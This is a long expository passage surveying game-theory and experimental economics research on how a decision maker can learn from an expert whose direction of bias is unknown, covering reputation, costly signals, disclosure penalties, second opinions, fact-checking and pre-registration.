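Politicians have the same problem when they tell voters what they believe. In *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, Kartik and Van Weelden (2019) ask why some candidates profess views that their voters don't share. In their model, a candidate either shares the voters' preferences or is biased away from them. They show that voters learn nothing from campaign talk if candidates don't care about their later reputation. Voters prefer a candidate who shares their views, and both kinds of candidate want to win, so both say the same thing.

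One exception is Schnakenberg's *Directional cheap talk in electoral campaigns*, which finds equilibria in which two candidates' free messages reveal the direction in which each leans from the centre. Policy has several dimensions in this model, and the result relies on symmetry. Roughly, if no direction wins more votes than another, a candidate has no reason to misstate hers. The solvent expert's case lacks this symmetry, because one declaration helps her warning and the other hurts it.

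### Speaking against one's interest

Perhaps the warning itself shows which way she leans. People often trust a claim because it seems to harm the person who makes it, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. The expert says that the solvent is dangerous.
2. She loses if the official believes her.
3. Nobody invents a claim that would harm her if believed.
4. So the solvent is dangerous.

Premise 2 states the direction of her bias. If the official knows that direction from another source, the argument is good, and it explains why investors could believe bad news from Morgan and Stocken's stock analysts. But if he doesn't know which way she leans, he can't infer premise 2 from the warning. He would have to conclude that she is speaking against her interest because she sounds candid, and an overstater would sound the same. Premise 2 must also hold for all her interests together. A fee from the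 solvent's maker does not establish it if her laboratory's grants grow with public alarm.

The two-word model shows how much certainty the argument needs. If 40% of the experts are still honest and all the others are understaters, only honest experts ever say "dangerous", so the word is conclusive. If a few of the understaters are replaced with overstaters, the word is no longer conclusive, because overstaters can say it too.

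| Overstaters | Understaters | Chance of danger after "dangerous" | Chance that the warning came from an overstater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 59% | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 55% | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.37 | 0.79 |

In the third row, understaters outnumber overstaters by eleven to one, yet after a warning the official still sees almost a one in three chance that the solvent is safe. Danger is still rare, so every 100 experts give only 8 honest warnings, compared with 5 from overstaters. If danger were as likely as safety, the same share of overstaters (5%) would leave his belief that the solvent is dangerous at 0.90. An argument from interest is therefore weakest for surprising claims, which are the claims people most often use it to support.

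The table also shows that nobody in this model speaks against her interest, which makes premise 3 odd. An understater never warns, so the official who hears a warning knows it didn't come from one. When he believes the warning, it is because it probably came from an honest expert.

Real understaters may have some conscience. If they admit to danger half the time when they find it, then with 5% overstaters, the official's belief that there is danger after a warning rises from 0.69 to 0.78. He is right to give warnings more weight, because some now come from people whom the warnings hurt, but he still can't tell those warnings from the overstaters'.

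### Leaning the other way

An expert who worries about seeming to overstate danger could call a few questionable solvents safe and warn only about the one that matters.

*Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) studies experts who worry that their advice will make them look biased. In its example, a social scientist who isn't racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy that she thinks is wrong. In the model she cares only about good decisions, now and later, and she protects her reputation to keep her influence over the later ones.

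Applied to the solvent example, the model has two rounds. In each round, a solvent is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the expert's tests are usually but not always right. She is either unbiased or an overstater. After the first decision, everyone learns whether the solvent was dangerous, and the official revises his opinion of her before she advises him again.

Suppose that 40% of experts are unbiased, that tests are right three times in four, and that unbiased experts report their results truthfully while biased ones always say what suits them. The first row of the next table is Morris's case, in which all the biased experts are overstaters. In the other rows, some are understaters. Each entry is the official's probability that the expert is unbiased, after the truth comes out.

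| The other 60% of experts | Correct warning | False alarm | Correct reassurance | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overstaters | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% overstaters, 10% understaters | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 30% of each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The expert's reputation starts at 0.40. In the first row, a warning lowers her reputation even if she turns out to be right, and a reassurance raises it even if she turns out to be wrong. So an unbiased expert whose tests point to danger has a reason to say "safe".

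She also has a reason not to, since she would mislead the official about the solvent in front of them. With these numbers, and with overstaters who care equally about both rounds, she tells the truth unless the second decision matters to her about ten times as much as the first. Morris also finds more generally that honest experts withhold the truth to protect their reputations only on matters that are minor compared with what they expect to advise on later. But an expert may consider many questions minor compared with her whole career.

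If the later decision matters enough, experts can no longer show that they are unbiased by leaning the other way. Once honest experts often say "safe" regardless of their results, the official learns little about the solvent from the word, so saying it falsely does less harm and they say it more. A warning now damages overstaters' reputations more and persuades nobody, so they no longer warn more often than honest experts do. Eventually, the official learns nothing from any expert's report. Experts who care more about showing that they are unbiased are therefore less able to show it.

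In the last row, however, the official equally suspects bias in either direction, so being right raises the expert's reputation and being wrong lowers it, whichever word she uses. Morris notes that truthful advice is then always an equilibrium, but only because there are two possible signals. If there were many, unbiased experts would move their advice toward the middle to avoid seeming biased in either direction.

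In the middle row, where the receiver suspects one bias more than the other, most of the problem returns. A false reassurance still leaves the expert with a better reputation than a correct warning does. But saying "safe" doesn't show that she is unbiased, because before the truth is known, it rules out that she is an overstater but raises the probability that she is an understater from 0.10 to 0.33.

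The same thing can happen without a second round. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, study a salesperson who can recommend either of two products and earns nothing if the customer leaves without buying. If the customer suspects that the first product pays a higher commission, he discounts a recommendation for it. A salesperson with equal commissions does best to recommend the second product, even when the first is better, and laboratory subjects in the salesperson's role did so.

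Evidence doesn't always solve this problem. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach 2025) models experts who can withhold results but not forge them, and assumes that biased experts may be more likely to have looked for results. Suppose half of all experts are unbiased, and that 30% of the unbiased experts and 60% of the biased ones have a result. If everyone with a result published it, a published result would come from an unbiased expert only a third of the time, while silence would come from one 64% of the time. Having a result would therefore suggest bias, whatever the result showed. In one of the paper's examples, experts who care enough about their reputation all hide a result, even though the official and both types of expert would like the official to act on it.

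Orzach's remedy is for the expert to promise full publication before she sees the results, as researchers do when they register a study in advance. If the official assumes that anyone who refuses is biased, and experts care enough about being thought biased, they all make the promise. This gets the facts out without revealing which experts are biased. It also requires somebody, such as a journal or a sponsor, to hold them to the promise.

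### The unlikely advocate

Sometimes a person persuades the public by arguing against their own known leaning. Richard Nixon, a longtime anti-communist, opened relations with communist China in the early 1970s. For ten years Menachem Begin opposed trading land for peace, but as Israeli prime minister he returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) explains such episodes by what voters can learn from a proposal when the government knows more than they do.

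A 1995 working paper by Cukierman and Tommasi contains a simple version with a referendum. The facts favour a right-wing policy with probability p, a left-wing policy with probability p, and otherwise leaving things as they are. Only the leader knows which of the three the facts favour. Voters know the leader is on the left. The leader proposes a policy, and the voters accept or reject it.

Let p be 0.2. A left-wing leader proposes the left-wing policy when the facts favour it, and also when they favour no change, because she likes the policy anyway. She proposes the right-wing policy only when the facts favour it. Voters who see her propose the right-wing policy are therefore certain that it is justified, and they accept it. If she proposes the left-wing policy, the chance that the facts support her is only

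p / (1 − p) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

and they vote it down. A right-wing leader with the same proposal would have won.

This depends on how strongly she leans. She has to lean left enough to propose the left-wing policy when the facts are neutral, or voters would have no reason to distrust her on it. But she can't lean so far that she would propose it even when the facts are against it. Also, p has to be below a third, so that big changes are seldom justified. Otherwise voters would accept left-wing proposals from her too.

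This is the argument from interest with premise 2 filled in. Voters knew Nixon was an anti-communist from the two decades before his trip to China, not from the trip itself.

It is worth asking how sure they have to be. Suppose voters see a chance d that the leader has secretly changed sides and would now propose the right-wing policy whenever the facts allow. Their belief that the policy is justified, once she proposes it, is then

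p / (p + d(1 − 2p))

With p at 0.2, a one in ten chance that she has changed sides lowers the voters' belief that the policy is justified from 1 to 0.77. They still vote for it, because they only need to think it more likely justified than not. Their belief falls to a half when d reaches a third, and beyond that she loses her advantage. So an unlikely advocate can still persuade an audience that has some doubt about which way she is biased, at least when the audience faces a yes-or-no choice. An official who chooses a rule from a continuous scale would adjust it in response to any doubt.

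In another version, voters choose between two parties and don't know exactly how far each one leans, because that shifts with the party's internal politics. Moderate right-wing policies then mostly come from the right-wing party, but very right-wing ones are more likely to come from the left-wing party, and the most extreme can come only from the left-wing party. Voters can be quite unsure how far a party leans, but the model assumes they always know which party is further left.

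Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, voters can't tell whether an issue depends on information, in which case everyone might come to agree, or on values, in which case they never will. Only a right-wing president can then credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable.

The solvent expert would be in Nixon's position if the official had known for years that she worked for the solvent's maker. But he doesn't know this, and he can't learn it from her warning.

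### Admitting to the bias that people suspect

The sender could also admit her bias. Kartik and Van Weelden argue that voters may prefer a politician they know is biased to one who might be. If so, a biased candidate can gain by admitting it.

The reason is that politicians who are still under suspicion choose policy badly in office. Suppose the winner must choose between a policy of 0 and a policy of 2, and voters want the higher one whenever the state is above 1. A politician who leans toward the higher policy and doesn't care what people think switches to it at 0.9, which is a small error. A politician whose leaning is in doubt wants to look unbiased, and so avoids the higher policy, which biased politicians choose more often. If this raises the switching point by 0.2, an unbiased politician switches at 1.2 and a biased one at 1.1.

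If all states near 1 are equally likely, the voters' loss is proportional to the square of the error in the switching point. The squared error is 0.01 for the openly biased politician. If the other politician is equally likely to be biased or not, it averages (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. The voters therefore do better with the openly biased politician, although they would do best with one they knew to be unbiased.

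Kartik and Van Weelden find that talk can be informative in equilibrium when politicians care enough about their reputation and at least as much about winning office. Unbiased candidates always say they share the voters' views, while biased ones sometimes say so and sometimes admit they don't. An unbiased candidate would lose more by claiming to be biased than a biased one would by admitting it, because her later decisions would tend to earn her a better reputation. On this view, Nixon could go to China because he didn't have to worry about looking soft on communism, whereas a more moderate president might have. The episode also fits Cukierman and Tommasi's different account, in which voters learned something about the facts from Nixon's support for the policy.

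An adviser gains less from admitting a bias than a politician does. The politician still makes the decision, and makes it better without worrying about appearances. The solvent expert only gives advice, and if she admits that she always wants the strictest rule, the official will stop listening. Kartik and Van Weelden point out that a known bias also makes communication worthless in Morris's model.

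Voters believe the candidate's admission because it is unwelcome to them, and a candidate who shares their views would rather not make it. But if the expert admitted that she leans toward lax rules, her warning would become more persuasive, so every overstater would like to make the same admission.

### Paying to prove it

If words are too easy to copy, she could do something expensive, such as publicly promising to take no work from ventilation companies for five years. Suppose the official can check that she keeps the promise. An overstater who made it would give up, say, $10,000 in fees. An understater would give up only $2,000, because those companies hardly ever hire her. Convincing the official that she is an understater is worth $5,000 to either of them.

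The understater makes the promise, since she pays 2 and gains 5. The overstater doesn't, since she would pay 10 and gain 5. In general, an act proves the direction of a sender's bias if

cost to the true type < value of being believed < cost to the mimic

where every cost is net of anything else that the act brings in.

Acts that impress an official often impress other people too. Suppose the promise also gets the expert into the newspapers, and this publicity is worth 6. The promise still looks like a sacrifice of 10, but the overstater now gets 6 back in publicity, so she loses only 4 on net. She gains 5 in credibility, which leaves her ahead by 1.

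She gains only if the official believes her completely, and he won't if he knows about the publicity. As more overstaters copy the promise, it becomes less convincing and they gain less by copying it. The next table shows the equilibrium if the two directions of bias are equally likely at the start and the value of credibility rises in proportion to his belief, up to 5.

| Value of the publicity | Overstaters who make the promise | Official's belief that someone who makes it is an understater |
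|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | none | 100% |
| 6 | 25% | 80% |
| 7 | 67% | 60% |
| 7.5 or more | all | 50% |

A side benefit can make the signal uninformative even if it covers only part of the cost. When publicity is worth 7.5, the promise still costs the overstater 2.5, but the official learns nothing from it. If he doesn't know about the publicity, he may end up worse off than if he had learned nothing, because he will trust an overstater completely.

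Wasting money doesn't help a sender show which way she is biased. Kartik describes work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks on "burned money", which costs every sender the same. If the sender can burn enough, there are equilibria in which she reveals everything she knows about the state. That works when the senders with the most to prove also gain the most from being believed. For the direction of bias, the opposite may well be true, because an overstater probably wants her warning believed more than an understater does and so would be willing to burn more.

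Alternatively, the expert could buy shares in the solvent's maker. Suppose a strict rule is worth 5 to her but would reduce the value of the shares by 8. She then loses 3 overall if the official believes her warning. The shares give her a new bias without revealing the old one, but that is just as good for the official. He has to see everything she owns, because a hidden stake in the ventilation company could offset her loss on the shares.

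In practice the observer will seldom know what an act is worth to the person who performs it. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem in *Muddled Information*. Each sender has a "natural action", which she would take if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a "gaming ability", which determines how easily she can do more. In their slides *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik include the sender's private gain and her willingness to cheat in gaming ability. The observer wants to learn the natural action but sees only what she does. A large sacrifice may come from an expert who is deeply worried about the solvent or from one who gains a lot by seeming worried, and the observer can't tell which from a single act. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Showing the act to a larger audience can also make it less informative to the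 people who were already watching.

An example with numbers comes from the linear model of Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Let η be the sacrifice that an expert would make anyway and γ her gaming ability. If the official's estimate of η rises by β for each extra unit of sacrifice he sees, she makes a sacrifice of

x = η + βγ

Suppose η and γ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. An official who ignored the sacrifice would have an average squared error of 1. If he took it at face value, with β = 1, his error would be the same, because experts would exploit his trust. If he kept adjusting β to fit the behaviour it produced, he would settle at a β of about 0.68 and an error of 0.32.

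The official could do slightly better by reacting even less. With β at about 0.59, experts exaggerate less and his error falls to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that an observer gains by committing to underuse such data. Keeping that commitment takes some discipline, because once experts have toned down their gestures, the official's best response is to raise β to about 0.74. If he starts reacting more strongly, β soon returns to 0.68.

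### A record

The official may consult the same expert many times and find out later whether she was right. If biased experts always said what suited them, he would soon know the direction of her bias. If, as before, 40% of experts are honest, 30% are biased in each direction, and tests are right three times in four, one false alarm raises the probability that she is an overstater from 0.30 to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.92.

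But a biased adviser knows that the decision maker is tracking her record. Sobel (1985) and Bénabou and Laroque (1992) study this in models that Morris summarises. In these models, the biased adviser wants the opposite of what the decision maker wants. She sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it. In Bénabou and Laroque's version, advisers can also be honestly mistaken, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the adviser lied.

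A good record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the official thinks an expert is equally likely to be honest or biased, and that a biased one would tell the truth nine times in ten on small matters. After five correct statements from an expert whose tests are never wrong, the chance that she is honest rises only from 0.50 to 0.63. After twenty, it is 0.89. He can also check her statements only when the truth comes out. If he bans the solvent because of her warning, he may never find out whether it would have hurt anyone.

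Morris distinguishes two benefits of a track record. It may discipline biased experts, so that they give better advice, and it may sort them from unbiased ones. These benefits can conflict. If tests were perfect and experts cared enough about the future, there would be an equilibrium in which every expert told the truth, because a single error would mark her as biased. The official would then get excellent advice but learn nothing about which way any expert leaned until a decision was important enough for an expert to sacrifice her reputation.

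## Second sources, checks and penalties for silence

The official may not need to know which way the expert is biased, because he could penalize her for silence, consult somebody else or test the solvent himself in either case. But she will adjust to whatever he does, sometimes by telling him less.

### A price on silence

So far, the expert could show or hide her report at no cost, but in practice either choice may have one. A *disclosure cost* is the burden of showing evidence. For example, lawyers may have to sort and redact documents, or a drinks company that lists its ingredients may reveal its recipe to rivals. A *concealment cost* is the burden of hiding evidence, such as a fine, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over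 11 years. Only the net cost c matters in their model. It is the disclosure cost minus the concealment cost, so it is negative when hiding costs more than showing.

The single-minded experts want either the strictest or the laxest rule, and both kinds are equally likely. The report is equally likely to show any level of danger from 0 to 1, and the official sets a rule of 0.5 after silence. Showing the report has a cost c, which matters as much to the expert as moving the rule by c. With this cost, an overstater shows her report only if the result is above 0.5 + c, and an understater only if it is below 0.5 − c. Each therefore stays silent with probability 0.5 + c.

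| Net cost | Overstaters hide results | Understaters hide results | Chance of silence | Official's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure cost of 0.1 | below 0.6 | above 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.042 |
| None | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.042 |
| Concealment cost of 0.1 | below 0.4 | above 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.041 |
| Concealment cost of 0.25 | below 0.25 | above 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| Concealment cost of 0.4 | below 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
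| Concealment cost of 0.5 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.1 cuts silence by a fifth but barely improves the official's decisions. It first prompts reports of results near 0.5, where his rule after silence was already almost right. An overstater who has found the solvent harmless gains the most from silence, so she is the last to report. An official who judged the penalty by the number of extra reports would greatly overestimate its benefit.

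If the receiver knew which way the expert leaned, he would need no penalty, because he could assume that silence hid the result she least wanted to show, and she would then disclose everything. If he has any doubt about her bias, however small, only a penalty of at least 0.5 eliminates silence. Whatever rule he sets after silence is at least 0.5 from one end of the scale, and an expert with a result at that end may gain that much by hiding it. When the doubt is small, though, silence is rare even with a lower penalty. If he is 99% sure that she overstates, a penalty of 0.3 cuts the chance of silence from 10% to 1%.

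Modest biases need smaller penalties. With squared losses, an expert with a bias of 0.2 loses only 0.04 when she shows her report, so she can't gain more than 0.04 by hiding it. A penalty of 0.04 for silence makes her disclose everything.

The official also has to find out that she hid something. Suppose he discovers a quarter of hidden results and imposes no fine. A single-minded overstater who has found a danger of 0 still hides it, because discovery only leaves her with the rule of 0 she would have got by disclosing. To make her disclose, the fine has to be worth three times as much to her as moving the rule by 0.5. If he discovered half of hidden results, a fine worth as much as moving the rule by 0.5 would be enough.

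### Why a second source changes the first

Suppose the official will also get independent evidence, perhaps from a second expert or his own test. The effect on the first expert follows from a theorem in *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020). When two people disagree, each expects new evidence to move the other's belief, on average, toward her own, and expects more informative evidence to move it further.

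For example, let the solvent be either dangerous or safe, and let the expert's report put the chance of danger at 0.3. She hides the report, and the official believes 0.5. He then runs a test that is right three times in four. If it indicates danger, he will believe 0.75, and otherwise 0.25. He thinks the two results equally likely, so he expects no change on average. But she thinks the chance of a positive result is only 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4, so she expects his belief to average

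0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45

She would expect 0.37 with a test that is right nine times in ten, and 0.3 with a perfect test. The theorem holds only on average, so a particular result can still push the two further apart. If there are more than two possible states, the theorem also requires the beliefs and the test results to be ordered in a regular way.

Now suppose staying silent carries a penalty of 0.1. With no further evidence coming, an overstater with a result of 0.4 is just willing to stay silent, because the official's belief of 0.5 is worth the penalty to her. If more evidence is coming, she expects that belief to fall toward 0.4, so silence gains her less than the penalty and she shows her report. An understater with a result of 0.6 expects the belief to rise toward 0.6, which also reduces her gain from silence, so she shows hers too.

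A disclosure cost reverses this. With a cost of 0.1, an overstater with a result of 0.6 was just willing to pay to show it. If the official's belief is likely to move toward 0.6 without her help, she would rather save the money. An understater with a result of 0.4 reasons the same way. Kartik and colleagues point out that the two kinds of expert expect the official's belief to move in opposite directions, yet both become more open under a concealment cost and less open under a disclosure cost. The official can therefore predict the effect without knowing which kind he faces.

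If the official's test is right with probability q, the chance of silence in this example is

0.5 + c / (4q(1 − q))

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1.

| Official's own test | Silence with a disclosure cost of 0.1 | Silence with a concealment cost of 0.1 | Concealment cost that ends silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Right 75% of the time | 63% | 37% | 0.38 |
| Right 90% of the time | 78% | 22% | 0.18 |

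A good test therefore works well with a penalty for silence, because it reduces the penalty the official needs. With neither kind of cost, the test would not change the expert's choice, because she would still want the official's belief to be as favourable as possible before the new evidence arrived.

Two experts with independent evidence affect each other in the same way that a test affects one expert. Under a concealment cost, each expert's openness makes the other's silence less rewarding, so both reveal more than either would alone. Under a disclosure cost, each relies on the other and reveals less. In the example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, the 75% test still reduces the official's average squared error about whether the solvent is dangerous from 0.21 to 0.16. But Kartik and colleagues construct a case with squared losses in which adding a second expert with the opposite bias leaves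 him worse off. Lowering the disclosure cost can also hurt him when he has several experts. Because preparing evidence for litigation is expensive, Kartik and colleagues caution against assuming that adversarial court procedures bring out more of the facts.

These results assume that the experts' evidence is independent once the truth is given. Two experts who hold the same report are a more promising case. Suppose there are no costs, and each expert is an overstater with probability L, independently of the other. The report stays hidden only if both lean against it. The single-expert calculation then gives a rule of 1 − L after silence, and a chance of silence of L(1 − L), which is the square of the chance with one expert. If L is 0.99, the chance falls from about 10% to about 1%. The official does not need to know which reports each expert would show him. However, the second expert adds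 nothing if the same company pays both.

### When a second opinion is only an opinion

An expert without hard evidence can become less honest when there is a second opinion. Battaggion and Karakoç (2022), in *On the bright side of correlation information transmission*, study experts who each have one rough signal, which is "high" with probability θ when the state is θ. Moderate experts have a small bias, while radical experts want a much higher action and, in the equilibrium of interest, always say "high".

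A moderate expert with a low signal may tell the truth because a lie would move the action too far. If she is the only expert and is known to be moderate, "low" leads to an action of 1/3 and "high" to 2/3. Lying raises the action by 1/3, so she prefers the truth if her bias is below 1/6. With two such experts, each report moves the action by only 1/4, so a lie is less likely to overshoot. Doubt about bias also weakens her incentive to be honest, because the official discounts every "high". The table shows the largest upward bias at which a moderate expert is still honest, assuming the experts' signals are independent.

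| Share of radical experts | One expert consulted | Two experts consulted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.139 | 0.114 |

Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, concludes that a decision maker who is worried enough about extreme bias may do better with one expert than with two. For example, a moderate expert with a bias of 0.13 would tell the truth if an official consulted her alone, even if one expert in five were radical, but would lie if he also consulted a colleague. In the laboratory, Minozzi and Woon (2019) found that receivers did no better with a second opinion, whichever way the advisers leaned.

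Battaggion and Karakoç find that two experts who draw on overlapping information can be more useful than two independent ones if both the overlap and the uncertainty about bias are large. If both experts probably saw the same signal and only one says "high", the official has reason to suspect that expert of being a radical.

### Competing to be hired

The official might be able to use competition to learn the experts' biases before he asks about the solvent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study this in a two-stage model. In the first stage, each expert says whether her bias is b_h or b_l. She knows nothing about the danger yet, and the statement itself does not affect her payoff. In the second stage, the official hires one expert, who learns the danger and gives him advice he cannot verify.

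With only one expert, they prove that she never reveals her bias in any equilibrium where the advice is worth having. The official might offer a better hearing to an expert who admits to the larger bias, by letting her use more categories when she reports the danger. But any offer good enough to make the more biased expert confess would also tempt the less biased one to make a false confession. If the official allows m categories after the claim b_h and n after the claim b_l, the two kinds' gains from swapping labels add up to

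(b_h − b_l)² × (2 − 1/n − 1/m)

This is positive unless n and m are both 1, in which case he learns nothing from the advice.

Their examples use two upward biases of different sizes, but the formula also covers biases in opposite directions, where the gap is wider and the expert is more tempted to misrepresent her bias. With biases of +0.1 and −0.1 and two categories each, an expert known to overstate has an expected loss of 0.041. If the official mistakes her for an understater, he corrects her report upward, as she wants, and her loss falls to 0.021. An understater gains as much by passing for an overstater.

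Two experts can do better because each wants the job and neither knows what the other will say. In one example, each expert's bias is either 1/6 or 1/5. If both experts claim the same bias, the official picks one at random and listens to her. If the claims differ, he hires the one who claims the smaller bias but ignores her advice. Honesty about bias is then an equilibrium if between 61% and 81% of experts have the larger bias. To learn the biases this way, the official has to forgo advice whenever the claims differ.

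Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give an example in which the official does better than he could without asking about bias. When the experts' claims about their bias differ, he uses a public lottery that picks the more biased expert 65% of the time. An expert with the larger bias suffers more from being passed over. The example works when about 7% to 9% of experts have the larger bias, so it shows that competition can help but gives little reason to expect that it will.

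Getting competing experts to reveal the direction of their bias is harder still. If the biases are +0.1 and −0.1 and both kinds of expert are equally badly off without the job, no hiring rule makes both kinds honest about their bias while keeping the advice informative. The rule can depend only on what the experts say, and whenever the official listens to their advice, the gain from claiming the opposite bias remains. He could separate the two kinds only if one lost more by being passed over and he hired that kind more often. To do this, he would need to know how much the job matters to each kind.

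### Checking the claim itself

The official can check what the expert says about the solvent instead of asking about the expert herself. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, ask whether being able to check makes senders more truthful. Their sender receives a long series of signals about a yes-or-no state, each right, say, 75% of the time, and sends a message after each one. An honest sender passes the signals on, while a single-minded one ignores them and sends "dangerous" 75% of the time, as often as an honest sender would if the solvent were dangerous.

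The receiver can't tell these cases apart even after infinitely many messages. If he starts with a 0.2 chance of danger and a 0.4 chance that the sender is honest, he ends with a 0.29 chance of danger, the same as after a single "dangerous" from a sender who was either honest or an overstater.

Cheng and Hsiaw then let receivers learn the true state for a fee. A receiver loses 1 by acting wrongly, so if the fee is 0.1, he pays it only when he puts the chance of danger between 0.1 and 0.9 after hearing the messages. Suppose all receivers put the chance that a sender is honest at 0.4 but start with different beliefs about the solvent. Those who initially put the chance of danger between about 6% and 84% pay to check. Those who started above that range accept the warning without checking, and those who started below it dismiss the warning.

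The single-minded sender therefore keeps up her imitation. She loses the receivers who check, but she would have lost them by being honest too, and she keeps the alarmed ones. The check helps the receivers whose minds it changes, while the others who pay for it learn only that they would have acted correctly anyway. The check doesn't make the messages more informative. Cheng and Hsiaw argue that the same holds when the fact-checker is a second source whose motives are also in doubt, and such a source may be least attractive to the receivers who most need one.

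If the truth always comes out later and the sender cares about being thought honest, some biased senders report truthfully. Others care too much about their reputations to imitate an honest sender, but too little to be honest. With these senders, the only equilibrium left is one in which the messages convey no information.

A receiver with some knowledge of his own can also compare sources. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who hears from an expert and an uninformed quack. Each wants only to be picked. The state lies between −1 and 1, and the judge has a private measurement of it that is off by no more than some known amount. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the judge rejects any claim too far from the measurement. If the measurement is off by at most 0.2, no more than a fifth of the quack's claims pass this test.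 The test works well against an uninformed source, but a biased expert knows the truth and can exaggerate by an amount too small for the receiver's measurement to detect.

An official who relies on voluntary testing may find that fewer people volunteer when the test is more accurate. Suppose the solvent's maker, who wants him to think the solvent is safe, can submit it to an outside laboratory at a cost of 0.1. The maker's private estimate of the chance that the solvent is safe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the test is uninformative, every maker submits, because the official would assume the worst about one that didn't. If the test is perfect, makers with an estimate below 0.2 don't submit. A maker with a low estimate benefits from being grouped with more confident makers who submit, but an accurate test removes that benefit. Kartik and colleagues prove in their paper on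 the theorem that, under fairly general conditions, fewer agents volunteer for a test the more informative it is. The official avoids this problem if he orders the test himself, and the result then means the same to him whoever pays the expert.

### Registering tests in advance

If only the expert can run the tests, the official can require her to register each one before she sees the result. The effect depends on whether she must also publish the results.

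Suppose first that registration only proves that a test exists. A known overstater then discloses more results, as she did when the chance that she had run tests rose from 50% to 90%. The effect is similar when the official is nearly sure of the expert's direction. For example, suppose a single-minded expert is an overstater with probability 0.99, and that without a register the official would think there was a 50% chance she had run no test. Registration lowers the rule he sets after silence from 0.42 to 0.09, and an expert with a result hides it 10% of the time instead of 42%. But if the two directions are equally likely, the rule after silence is 0.5 and she hides half of her results, with or without the register. Registration rules out the(possibility that she had no test to report, but the official still does not know whether she is hiding a low result or a high one.

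A duty to publish whatever the registered test finds is far stronger, because it removes the choice to withhold before either kind of expert knows what she would like to hide. Orzach proposed the same promise for experts who worry about looking biased. The duty still needs enforcing, and the register helps by showing which results are missing. The official can then fine an expert who withholds a result without fining one who never ran a test. Without a register, a penalty for silence would fall on both, since an expert cannot prove that she has no evidence.

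The official should also check what the registered tests can show. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023) concludes that the right type of verifiability is in the direction of the expert's bias. An official who doesn't know that direction would have to insist on tests that could establish either a high danger or a low one. He also has to make sure that the expert registers each test before she runs it. Otherwise she could try tests privately and register only those whose results she already likes, so she would still control what the published record contains even if it included every registered test.

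## How people read biased senders in experiments

The official in these models reasons perfectly, but real people may not. Economists have therefore had volunteers, mostly students, play the sender and the receiver, paid them according to a model's rules and recorded what they did. In most of these experiments the receiver knows which way the sender is biased, so his task is easier than the official's.

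### Silence from a sender with a known bias

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play a disclosure game for 45 rounds. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to the sender, who could report it or stay silent but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses and senders earned more for higher ones. Everyone knew these rules, including that the sender always had a number. In equilibrium, senders report every number from 2 up, and a receiver who hears nothing guesses 1.

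Senders reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. When a sender stayed silent, receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by not reporting it. Senders seem to have understood this, because their estimates of the receivers' guesses were close to the truth. Receivers understood senders less well. They thought senders had reported only about 27% of 2s, so they expected too many 2s among the hidden numbers.

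When a sender stayed silent, receivers guessed 2.24 on average. That guess would be about right if 28% of senders had no number to report, but the receivers knew that every sender had one.

Receivers improved with experience if they saw the true number after every round. Their average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and by the last 15 rounds they hardly overestimated hidden numbers. Multiplying the payoffs by ten for one extra guess made little difference. Switching roles without feedback also made little difference, even though people who had hidden low numbers themselves might have been expected to suspect others of doing the same. An official who never finds out what an expert hid lacks the feedback that helped these receivers.

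Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested two other changes that might make receivers more sceptical. Their 303 participants played a similar game without feedback, with two receivers for each sender. In one version, the two receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing separately. In another, the number was a restaurant's hygiene rating, which the owner could display or not. Neither change significantly affected the guesses. Senders also made mistakes. In the version with neither change, they hid more than a third of their 3s, although receivers guessed well below 3 when the sender stayed silent.

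A receiver might find silence easier to interpret if he could see the sender reveal one thing and hide another. Farina and Leccese (2025) tested this with 120 people in *Hiding a Flaw?*. Half played with one number. The other half played with two, and the sender could reveal both, either or neither. A receiver who sees a 5 next to a blank has good reason to think the hidden number is worse.

Senders expected receivers to notice this. On average, they thought receivers would guess 1.75 for a hidden number if the other number was revealed, and 1.97 if both were hidden. They also revealed 51% of their 2s, compared with 29% in the one-number game. But receivers did not become more sceptical, and their guesses about hidden numbers went up.

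| Version of the game | Average hidden number | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
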